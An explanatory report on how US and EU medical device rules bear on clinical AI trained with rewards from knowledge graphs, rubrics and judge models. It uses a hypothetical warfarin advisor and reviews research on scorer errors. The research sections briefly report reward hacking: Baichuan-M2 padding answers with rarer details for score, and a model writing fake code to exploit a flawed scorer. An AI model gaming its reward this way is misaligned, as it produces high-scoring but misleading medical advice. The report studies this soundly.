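# How Medical Device Regulators Should Treat AI Models Trained on Rewards from Automated Knowledge Sources

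## The rules for clinical AI software, and what a training reward is

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can legally be a medical device, just as a pacemaker is, and its maker must then meet a regulator's requirements before selling it. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union the main law is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR), and private organisations designated by member states, called notified bodies, assess most devices above the lowest risk class. A second European law, the AI Act of 2024, adds duties for artificial intelligence across many industries. These rules focus on the product's purpose, how well it works and how its maker controls the design. Some newer clinical programs also raise a question about the medical knowledge, outside the product itself, that other software used to mark their answers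 during training.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells hospitals a program that advises doctors on drug treatment. A doctor types in that a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and now has a fungal infection, and asks what to prescribe. The program, which runs on a language model, replies in prose. During development, the company had the model answer many similar practice questions. A scoring program compared each answer with a medical database, which holds facts such as "warfarin interacts with fluconazole" (a common antifungal drug), and gave it a score. No doctor read the answers. The company then adjusted the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. The product sold to hospitals contains no copy of the database and never consults it.

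The company applies to sell the program, and a reviewer has to decide whether the database matters. There is a reasonable case that it doesn't, because the reviewer can ask for the finished program to be tested on as many patients' cases as necessary, and regulators don't ask pacemaker companies which textbooks their engineers read. But the database was the only medical authority in that stage of training, so its gaps and outdated entries may have shaped what the program now recommends. A reviewer who doesn't know about the database won't know where to look for the resulting errors. No regulator has written a rule about this, so any answer has to come from general rules written for other purposes.

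### How a reward changes a model

The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The model has already learned to write fluent text from an enormous collection of documents, and it picks each word partly at random, so it can answer one question in several ways. Suppose it writes four answers to the warfarin question. Two warn about fluconazole and get a reward of 1; two recommend the drug without comment and get 0. The training software then very slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers like the first two a little more likely. It repeats this process with other questions many thousands of times.

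The reward is only a number, with no explanation. A model that has learned the interaction gets a 1, and so does a model that has only learned to add a warning whenever the word "warfarin" appears.

In the more familiar kind of training, developers show a model questions with correct answers, and an inspector can read the file to see what the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and developers use the database to mark each one with a one or a zero. The model learns from these marks, and the database itself may never appear in the training text. The phrase "training data" in legal rules therefore fits a file of worked examples more easily than a database used for marking.

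In this report, the reward source is the body of knowledge that answers are scored against. It can be a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as links between concepts, like the one in the example), a collection of clinical guidelines, or a set of rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good answer should contain. The scorer is the program or model that compares answers with the reward source and outputs the reward.

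Chatbot developers popularized a form of reinforcement learning in which human raters read pairs of answers and chose the better one. Since people are slow, developers trained a second model to predict the raters' choices, and that model assigned the rewards. Software therefore does most of the scoring there too, but its standard comes from people's reactions to the answers rather than from an existing knowledge source. A clinician comparing two answers about warfarin can object to something nobody thought to list, such as a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. With an automated source, the standard exists before the model writes anything. Curators or guideline committees usually wrote it for human readers, who fill gaps with their own judgment. The scorer can't fill those gaps unless its makers built in a way to do it, so a correct point that the source omits may receive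 no reward.

Automated scoring is cheap enough to use on millions of answers. A fixed program gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas human raters tire and disagree. Anyone who has kept the source and the scorer can also run the scoring again. But a wrong entry in a database can distort the score of every answer checked against it, whereas a human rater's mistake affects only one comparison.

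### When the FDA has a say

Under American law, software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. The FDA infers this intent largely from what the maker claims for the product. A language model that drafts hospital letters is not a device, but the same model becomes one if a company sells it to choose antibiotics. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the software consultancy Innolitics, quotes the statement that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

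Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, lists administrative software, wellness products, electronic patient records and certain decision support for health professionals. Decision support is excluded only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The warfarin program is a hard case. If it displays the guideline passage that supports its advice, the company can argue that a doctor can check it. But that passage may not be what produced the advice, because what the program learned through reinforcement learning is stored in its weights, where no doctor can review it.

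If the program is a device, its risk class settles most of what follows. Class I is low risk, class II moderate and class III high. There are three main routes to market:

- **510(k)**, named after a section of the statute, is the usual route for class II. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, in intended use, technological characteristics and performance.
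- **De Novo** is for devices of low or moderate risk that are new enough to have no predicate.
- **Premarket approval (PMA)** is for class III and requires clinical evidence.

Most AI devices so far have been class II and have come through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service. The warfarin program's maker would have trouble finding a predicate, because the FDA has no public record of clearing a language model that generates its own treatment advice. De Novo seems the more likely route, unless the FDA considered the risk high enough to require a PMA. On every route, the FDA evaluates the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, although a maker can now get planned changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

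FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the agency's closest document to the question about the database. It recommends what a maker should put in an application for an AI device, and how to manage the device's risks from design to use. It came out as a draft in January 2025, and in July 2026 the agency's website still marked it "Not for implementation". The FDA's device centre planned to finalise it, but FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the B-list, behind the centre's priorities, and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

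The quality management rule does bind manufacturers. A quality management system is the set of documented procedures a company uses to design, check and change its devices, and the FDA can inspect it. Since 2 February 2026, the American rule has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard that European device makers commonly follow. A company that wants to keep good records of its reward source could therefore write one set of procedures for both markets.

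### Europe's two layers

The MDR also defines a device by its purpose. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for medical ends such as diagnosis, prediction, prognosis or treatment. The regulation has no counterpart to the American exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. The classes run I, IIa, IIb and III. Under the software rule, a program that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a bad decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. A missed warfarin interaction can lead to a fatal bleed, so the company should not count on staying in IIa.

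For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body must examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, a process called conformity assessment. If the assessment is successful, the notified body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer declares conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. Europe has no central agency that does what the FDA does.

The AI Act applies in addition to the MDR. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs third-party assessment under the MDR. In practice, this covers most AI software in class IIa or above. The provider must manage risks, meet quality criteria for training and testing data, draw up technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.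 The notified body checks these requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment, so the provider does not need a separate approval.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Some lighter parts of the AI Act are in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that most of the transparency requirements have applied since August 2026. But a notified body that examined the warfarin program in December 2026 would judge its design and evidence under the MDR.

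Two provisions could keep the high-risk duties from applying to some devices even after 2028. First, a system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, so the company could launch in July 2028 and sell the same version for years. Systems intended for public authorities, a category that may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Second, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives protection equal to the AI Act's, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. Those requirements include the article on training data, which is probably the first place to look for a European rule that might cover a reward source.

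Medical devices nearly left this regime. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on 16 December 2025, proposed revising the MDR and moving it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A but not to those in Section B. As Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains, the AI requirements would then have reached devices only if the Commission wrote them into a further act under device law. The proposal obliged the Commission to take the requirements into account in such acts. However, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to leave devices in Section A, and the final Omnibus moved only machinery. The Commission's proposed changes to the MDR itself are in a separate bill,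 and the Omnibus enacts none of them.

The Omnibus also lists codes that specify which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. The warfarin program would fall under the code for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content. The code closest to reinforcement learning covers systems "that learn from their environment", but it sits under a heading that excludes generative AI. A notified body could therefore hold the right code for the program without having shown any knowledge of how it was trained with rewards.

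### What regulators have authorised so far

The Congressional Research Service put the number of AI devices authorised by the FDA at about 1,450 in June 2026. After its 4 September update, the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, 76 percent of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). These are mostly programs that do one bounded task, such as marking a suspicious region on a scan.

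Sources disagree on whether any of them uses generative AI. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised a generative device. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* also reports that there were none as of that month. However, Innolitics cites clearance K253281 as proof that a narrow language-model function can get through a 510(k). That clearance is for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Its maker announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

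The agency's own documents describe something more modest. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as a class II device in a letter of 23 December 2025, and the company's attached summary gives its common name as "drug dose calculator". The predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing program. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but mentions neither artificial intelligence nor a language model. The entry under clinical studies is "Not applicable". Any change the company makes under its change plan must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing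 logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

The evidence for the language model comes partly from the company's announcement and partly from a patent. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* relies on the patent, which describes a language model configured to hold the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm that contains the dose logic. Innolitics, a consultancy, interprets this as "conversation on the outside" with a fixed protocol inside, and assumes that the announcement and the clearance concern the same product.

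The two accounts may be compatible. The FDA has used "GenAI-enabled device" to mean one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality", and an official could reasonably decide that a voice interface feeding a fixed calculator does not meet that definition. The FDA's public list would not settle the question either. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, and it does not present the list as complete. The agency hopes to start tagging devices that contain language models. UpDoc probably does contain one, but its clearance is a poor precedent for the warfarin program because the medical decision in UpDoc comes from a clinician's protocol, and the public papers contain nothing about how the conversational part was trained.

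The FDA has given breakthrough designation to more ambitious products: a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI, and tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that draft reports on chest X-rays. The designation brings closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell. The FDA has also admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts them from premarket authorisation while companies collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Some patients may therefore use a generative device before the FDA has formally authorised one.

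Europe seems to have gone further. The German maker of Prof. Valmed, a language-model assistant for doctors, announced in 2025 that its product had a class IIb certificate under the MDR. If so, a notified body has already certified a program much like the one in the example. Outsiders can learn little from that decision, because European law doesn't require anything comparable to an FDA decision summary to be published for class IIb software.

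American policy is still forming. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative devices and asked for comments. Reuter (2026) reported in early November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that hundreds had arrived. The agency had not yet turned them into policy at that point.

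## How a medical knowledge source is turned into a reward

This section uses the hypothetical warfarin program to follow a reward from its source into a model. All details of the program, here and in later sections, are invented. The program advises doctors on drug interactions in patients who take anticoagulants, which are drugs that slow blood clotting, such as warfarin and apixaban. Its maker started with another company's general language model and trained it with rewards from a single release of a drug-interaction graph. The graph is licensed from a publisher, whose pharmacists compile the entries and issue a new release every quarter. As before, the program is sold without the graph.

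### From a graph entry to a change in the model

The graph stores each fact as a triple, which is two concepts and the relation between them. "Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" is one triple (CYP2C9 is a liver enzyme), and "CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin" is another. Together they explain why taking fluconazole with warfarin is dangerous. Fluconazole slows the enzyme, warfarin builds up in the blood, and the patient may bleed. Researchers call linked triples like these a path and each triple in it a hop, so this path has two hops.

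The graph contains facts but no questions, so the company uses a language model to write the questions. Software picks a path through the graph, and the language model turns it into a short case. In this example, the case is about a patient on warfarin who has a fungal infection. The path becomes the answer key. The model being trained then writes several answers to the case, four in this example.

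Software can't look up a paragraph of prose in a graph. Another language model therefore breaks each answer into separate claims, such as "fluconazole raises warfarin levels" and "the patient needs an extra clotting test within a week". The scorer compares every claim with the relevant triples and decides whether the graph supports it fully, partly or not at all. The anticoagulant program's maker borrowed its formula from Lung-R1, a real research model for lung disease:

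graph reward = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) ÷ all claims

Suppose an answer makes eight claims. The graph fully supports five, partly supports two and contains nothing about the last. With half credit for partial support, the reward is (5 + 1) ÷ 8, or 0.75. The score is the same whether the graph lacks the eighth claim because the claim is false or because no pharmacist has entered it yet. If the model had left that claim out, the answer would have scored 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86.

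The training software can't do much with 0.75 until it has other scores to compare it with. Most of the systems below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how far apart the rewards are. If the four answers score 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The best answer gets an advantage of +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get 0. The software then makes the words of the best answer more likely and the words of the worst less likely. It limits how much each training step can change these probabilities, so that one lucky answer can't alter the model drastically.

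The model therefore learns only from differences within a group. If all four answers score 0.9, or all four score 0.1, the model learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. In a group that scores 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the best answer gets almost exactly the same advantage, about 1.7, as the best answer in a group that scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. When four answers are nearly alike, whether the scorer counts one claim as partly or fully supported can determine which answer the model learns to repeat.

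### Rewards from knowledge graphs

A scorer can also use the path behind each question more directly. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a standard collection of medical concepts and the links between them. A language model wrote 24,660 multiple-choice questions from paths of one to three links and explained the right answer to each. They used 19,660 of these as worked examples for the model being trained to copy, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and kept 5,000 for reinforcement learning. Their main model had 14 billion weights and wrote two answers to each question. With only two answers, the group-relative formula reinforces the higher-scoring one by the same amount however small the difference in score.

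A correct choice earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 1. The scorer then looked for the path's concepts in the model's reasoning:

path reward = 1.2 × share of the path's words that appear + 0.3 if at least two appear

The maximum was 1.5, and repetitive text lost some of its reward. On the fluconazole path, reasoning that mentions fluconazole and warfarin but not the enzyme covers two of the three words and earns 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The formula doesn't check how the words are related, so "fluconazole has no effect on warfarin" would earn the same. A wrong choice whose reasoning mentions every concept on the path ends up with 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 for a right choice whose reasoning mentions none.

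Even so, the method improved test accuracy. The model answered 83.62 percent of 3,675 test questions correctly, compared with 75.95 percent for a version trained only on worked examples. The gain was largest on five-hop questions, at 11.1 percentage points, although the training questions had at most three hops. On the longest paths, the model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, much larger general models from late 2025. However, the test questions, training questions and rewards all came from the same graph, so a high score shows agreement with the graph, and medical accuracy only to the extent that the graph is correct.

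Kansal and Jha also tried different combinations of rewards on a smaller model, with 8 billion weights:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 70.86% |
| Then: path reward only | 79.29% |
| Then: right and wrong choices only, with the heavy penalty for wrong ones | 79.54% |
| Then: path reward, plus a simple reward for right choices | 68.03% |
| Then: path reward, plus the heavy penalty for wrong choices | 82.20% |
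| Then: path reward, simple reward, similarity to a sample explanation, and orderly-looking reasoning | 55.21% |

Every row used the same graph, and changing the formula alone moved accuracy from 55 to 82 percent. Two of the combinations left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. A manufacturer that told a reviewer only which graph it had used would be leaving out the formula, which is at least as important.

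Kansal and Jha's graph came from an established collection. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead built a new graph for each case, almost entirely with language models. The cases came from licensing exams, published case reports and a medical journal's diagnostic challenges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation for each case, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Three other models extracted triples from each remaining explanation, and the graph kept the triples that at least two of them had found. Software then traced the links back from the conclusion and removed shortcuts, which left a short chain of evidence. The final set contained about 10,000 cases and their graphs.

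The reward measures how much of this chain the model reproduces. It has separate parts for the concepts, the triples, and whether the recovered triples connect. If the model recovers three of the chain's four triples, but only two of those three connect, it gets 0.75 for the triples and 0.5 for the connection. The final answer and its format earn separate rewards.

Mu and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, which averaged 41.0 percent on three tests similar to the training material. Worked examples raised the average to 53.2 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 56.9. (These are simple means of the published scores; the paper reports higher averages for its own models.) When only the final answer earned a reward, the model scored barely higher than it had with worked examples alone. Kansal and Jha, by contrast, got most of their gain from rewarding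 the choice alone. The two projects differ in too many ways to explain the disagreement, but it is a reason not to assume that a graph reward adds a fixed amount.

"Graph" also means very different things in these two projects. The two-out-of-three vote in *MedCEG* confirms that a triple appears in Gemini's explanation, not that it is medically sound. The researchers did compare 1,000 explanations with the articles behind the cases, and another language model judged that the explanations contained 82 percent of the key evidence. The researchers warn that a flawed graph could reinforce wrong reasoning.

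The anticoagulant program's formula comes from *Lung-R1* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which clinicians had a larger role. *Lung-R1* built a graph of lung medicine with 59,038 concepts and 164,308 links from guidelines, exam materials and existing collections. The language model DeepSeek-R1 extracted the links, and clinicians led the quality control. A language model also proposed missing links for concepts that were important or had few connections, so some links may not be based on any guideline passage. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote questions from the graph, with extra weight on its less connected regions. Filtering left 11,578 questions, and a hospital supplied 3,569 anonymised patient records with diagnoses.

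The complete reward has three parts. Half depends on the diagnosis, which the scorer marks from 0 to 5. A quarter is the graph reward, which gives half credit not only to partly supported claims but also to claims that use a synonym. The last quarter is the share of reasoning steps that follow a valid link in the right direction: "drug A raises the level of drug B" does not support the reverse. If the anticoagulant program used all three, an answer with a 4 for its main recommendation, the graph reward of 0.75 and three valid steps out of four would get

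0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.775

On 300 new patient records, the 14-billion-weight version of Lung-R1 scored 4.3583 out of 5, the highest of 20 systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model from outside the project, scored 4.2107. But Zeng and colleagues found that their model already scored 4.3575 just before reinforcement learning, when it had been trained only on worked examples, so the graph-based rewards added 0.0008. The rewards raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 67.2 to 67.6 percent, which is one more correct answer out of 250. Written answers to questions about lung medicine improved more clearly, from 4.298 to 4.416 out of 5.

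Nearly all the improvement in diagnosis therefore came from the worked examples, and the hospital's patient records seem to have mattered most. In a test on the 7-billion-weight version, examples based on the records alone raised the diagnosis score from 3.70 to 4.26, while questions from the graph alone lowered it to 3.49. Using both raised it to 4.35. The graph also contributed to the record-based examples, because DeepSeek-R1 used it to write the explanations that led from each record to its diagnosis. A reviewer who asked only about rewards would miss both the records and this earlier use of the graph. In Kansal and Jha's experiment, reinforcement learning added more than seven points, so the relative contribution of worked examples and reinforcement learning varies from one model to another. Measuring it for a particular device requires testing the model before and after reinforcement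 learning, as both teams did.

### Rewards for finding and using literature

Some models search for documents while they write, and developers can reward the search itself. In *Med-R3*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 to 14 billion weights to search a library of about 1.09 million documents. The library held 600,000 research papers, 470,000 Wikipedia entries, 10,000 books and 10,000 clinical guidelines, so guidelines made up less than 1 percent of it.

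Most of the 10,521 training questions came from medical exams, and 429 concerned rare diseases. DeepSeek-R1 wrote several sample solutions to each question, a second model called DeepSeek-V3 graded them, and the researchers kept only those with top marks. The rewards changed as training went on:

- At the start, the model earned rewards for a correct answer, for reasoning that covered the same concepts and relations as a sample solution, and for searching at least three times.
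- Then the reward shifted to what the searches found. DeepSeek-V3 gave each document an evidence level from 1, the most credible, to 6. Each document earned 7 minus its level, so documents at levels 1, 2 and 6 earned 6, 5 and 1, an average of 4. The model earned more if a larger share of its reasoning came from the documents.
- In the final stage, only the answer and its format counted.

The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4 percent across the tests. A general-purpose method for training models to search, applied to the same data, reached 58.9 percent, and worked examples alone reached 56.6 percent. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, removing the reward for evidence levels lowered the score by 1.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 marked the answers in both training and the tests, so part of the gain could come from answers suited to its marking. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rewards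 from such models may pass on the models' biases.

This library stays in use after training, unlike the graph behind the anticoagulant program. A reviewer examining the finished device would find the library and could ask how the maker keeps it up to date. The sample solutions and evidence levels also shaped the model, but they would no longer be part of the product.

The scorer can do the searching instead. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) presents a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning rather than only the conclusion. It checks each step against retrieved documents. If the anticoagulant program gave the right warning but explained it by the wrong mechanism, this kind of scorer could mark down the faulty step. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a set of test cases for such scorers, describes Med-PRM and MedCEG as related approaches and notes that the established tests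 for step-by-step scorers come mainly from mathematics, which has no equivalent of a missed safety check. Because a process reward model is itself trained, a complete account of the reward would have to include that training.

### Rubrics and judge models

Some qualities of a good clinical answer are hard to store as links between concepts. For instance, a doctor would want the anticoagulant program to ask about kidney function before it suggests a dose. A rubric can list this as a criterion, and a judge model (a language model that scores answers) can check whether an answer meets it.

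In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each reference answer into a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, judged them. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

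A rubric for the fluconazole case might have four criteria. The answer should warn about bleeding (essential, weight 1.0), advise an earlier clotting test (important, 0.7) and suggest a different antifungal (optional, 0.3). It should not tell the patient to stop warfarin abruptly (a pitfall, 0.9). An answer that only warns about bleeding and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9 out of a possible 2.9, or 0.66.

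In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, with scores up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than when the judge had no rubric. But a single mark doesn't show which criteria the answer met, and Gunjal and colleagues accept that the weighted sum is easier to interpret. Both versions rely on the judge, and *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes give high marks for a criterion when the required content is missing.

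Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a language model. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians had written the criteria, and trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8 percent when trained with the physicians' rubrics, 35.9 percent with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers, and 32.0 percent with rubrics that a language model had written without them. In this experiment, the reference answers made more difference than who wrote the rubric. But the experiment trained only one small model, and GPT-4o mini graded both the training and test answers, so the result is a weak basis for a rule about who may write rubrics.

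The Chinese company Baichuan has used rubrics to train larger medical models. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a system for training the model on simulated clinical situations. That model's successor has 235 billion weights. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the earlier model tended to add rarer clinical details for small gains in its score, which increased the risk of false statements. For the new model, Baichuan kept the rubrics and added a separate fact checker.

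Some of the rubric criteria in *Baichuan-M3* change during training. A core set, derived from the question alone, stays fixed. The others are based on the model's own answers. A program looks for answers that score well despite a hidden fault and drafts a criterion to catch that fault, and human experts decide whether the criterion is sound. An approved criterion is used only if many answers fail it, and it is dropped once the model consistently meets it. The rubrics at the end of training may therefore differ considerably from those at the start.

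The fact checker splits each answer into claims, searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources for evidence, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Searching for thousands of claims at every step would be too slow, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or similar wording. By late in training, about 80 percent of claims matched a stored verdict. Dou and colleagues note that the system can mistake two claims for the same one when they differ slightly in dosage, and they try to correct for this elsewhere in the reward. Such a difference may determine whether a claim about an anticoagulant is correct.

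Refuted and uncertain claims both reduce the reward, by an amount that depends on the answer's rubric score. The penalty is close to zero below a rubric score of 0.75 and applies almost in full above 0.95. This is meant to let the model learn to reason before it has to be careful about facts, but it also means that a false claim in a mediocre answer barely lowers the reward.

The fact-checking stage cut refuted claims from 4.68 to 2.45 percent and uncertain claims from 3.64 to 2.07 percent, while the HealthBench score fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. The claim percentages come from a more thorough version of the fact checker used in training, which ran fresh searches instead of using stored verdicts. This makes them a better test than the training reward, but not an independent one.

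### Where people still enter

In none of these designs do clinicians mark the model's answers during training. They contribute earlier, by writing or checking some of the material.

| Project | What people contributed | What software did |
|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha | Curated the medical vocabulary behind the graph | Wrote the questions and explanations; matched words |
| Mu and colleagues | Wrote the original exam questions and case reports | Wrote the explanations; built the graphs; compared answers with them |
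| Zeng and colleagues | Wrote the guidelines; led quality control of the graph; diagnosed the hospital patients | Extracted and added links; wrote the questions; checked claims |
| Lu and colleagues | Wrote the exam questions and the documents in the library | Wrote and graded the sample solutions; rated the evidence; marked answers |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Wrote the HealthBench rubrics for one experiment | Wrote the other rubrics; marked answers |
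| Dou and colleagues | Approved new criteria; wrote the guidelines that the fact checker searches | Drafted criteria; marked answers; searched for evidence |

General-purpose language models wrote much of the material on the software side. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied explanations for two projects, DeepSeek's models wrote solutions and extracted links, and GPT-4o wrote rubrics. A company could truthfully tell a reviewer that it had trained its device "against a medical knowledge graph" whether pharmacists had compiled the graph over many years or three language models had extracted it from text written by a fourth.

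The anticoagulant program has one of the better sources, because pharmacists wrote every link in its graph. But a language model wrote the questions, and another split the answers into claims. The company's engineers decided, without any pharmacist taking part, that a partly supported claim should earn half a mark. If they had chosen zero, the answer with eight claims would have scored 0.625 instead of 0.75, and a different answer might have scored highest in its group.

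## How mistakes in the source reach the trained model

The maker of the anticoagulant program based the training rewards on one release of a drug-interaction graph. Five kinds of fault could have distorted those rewards, each favouring a different kind of bad answer.

| Fault | Example | What earns more reward |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | An entry has fluconazole speeding up the enzyme that clears warfarin, when the drug really slows it | The wrong advice |
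| Missing fact | The graph has no entry for a real interaction | Leaving out the warning |
| Outdated fact | An entry was right when a pharmacist wrote it, but newer evidence has overturned it | The old advice |
| Matching error | The scorer accepts a vague remark about safety as a warning about bleeding | Whatever wording the scorer accepts |
| High score without quality | Every statement matches, but the urgent advice comes in the ninth paragraph | Text that collects points |

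False, missing and outdated facts are faults in the reward source. Even with a perfect knowledge graph, the scorer could make matching errors, and the formula that turns matches into a number could give a poor answer a high score.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Scorers make many mistakes that do little harm. Suppose every good answer deserves a reward of 1 and every bad answer a reward of 0. The scorer wrongly rejects good answers at rate a and wrongly accepts bad ones at rate b. Good answers then earn 1 − a on average and bad answers earn b, so the difference is

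average gap = 1 − a − b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The model learns more slowly, but still in the right direction. If a and b add up to 1, the rewards carry no information, and if they add up to more than 1, training teaches the model to prefer bad answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of scorer errors, most of them in mathematics and code. In one experiment it describes, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the mathematics questions. The model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a standard test, compared with 76 percent when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed with only 30 percent reversed. The formula predicts slower learning at that rate, so it is only a guide. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which develops the theory, found that wrong acceptances often do more damage than wrong rejections,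 even when the gap is the same.

An average over all questions can hide a false fact. Suppose false entries affect 7 percent of the training questions and reverse the reward on each of them. Overall, the scorer accepts 93 percent of good answers and 7 percent of bad ones, a gap of 0.86. A scorer that made random mistakes at the same rate would have that gap on every topic, so training would still favor the right answer in the long run. With false entries, the gap is 1 on most questions but −1 on the affected 7 percent, where the wrong advice gets a higher reward and further training strengthens the mistake.

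This probably also explains why the mathematics model still performed so well. The reversed questions shared no particular mistake, so the model could still learn the general skill from the correct rewards. But when several questions depend on one false drug entry, their rewards all train the model to make the same error.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and repeated errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums with decimals, where software can check every answer, and built mistakes into the scorer. Random mistakes mostly delayed learning. A scorer that always rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

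Repeated wrong acceptances had worse effects. When the scorer accepted any answer close to the right one, it soon accepted almost everything, and the model stopped improving too early. A medical scorer that can't tell 2.5 mg of apixaban from 5 mg would make a similar mistake. When the scorer accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6 percent for this model, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct scorer. Egashira and colleagues could not predict these outcomes from the scorer's error rate at the start of training.

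Some repeated errors in the source have little effect on the trained model's overall accuracy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used real programming tests that let some faulty programs pass. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated in certain tasks, and the overall average did not reveal the problem.

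### False facts in medical graphs

Published checks of medical graphs have found 1 to 9 percent of sampled entries wrong. The lowest figure is from *MEDAKA* (2025), a graph that language models extracted from drug leaflets. Human reviewers judged 0.9 percent of 3,549 links wrong and another 2.5 percent only partly correct. *ChronoMedKG* (2026), which has 460,497 links, kept only those on which at least two language models agreed, much as Mu and colleagues did with their triples. A comparison with Orphadata, a rare-disease database, still gave an error rate of 7.3 percent.

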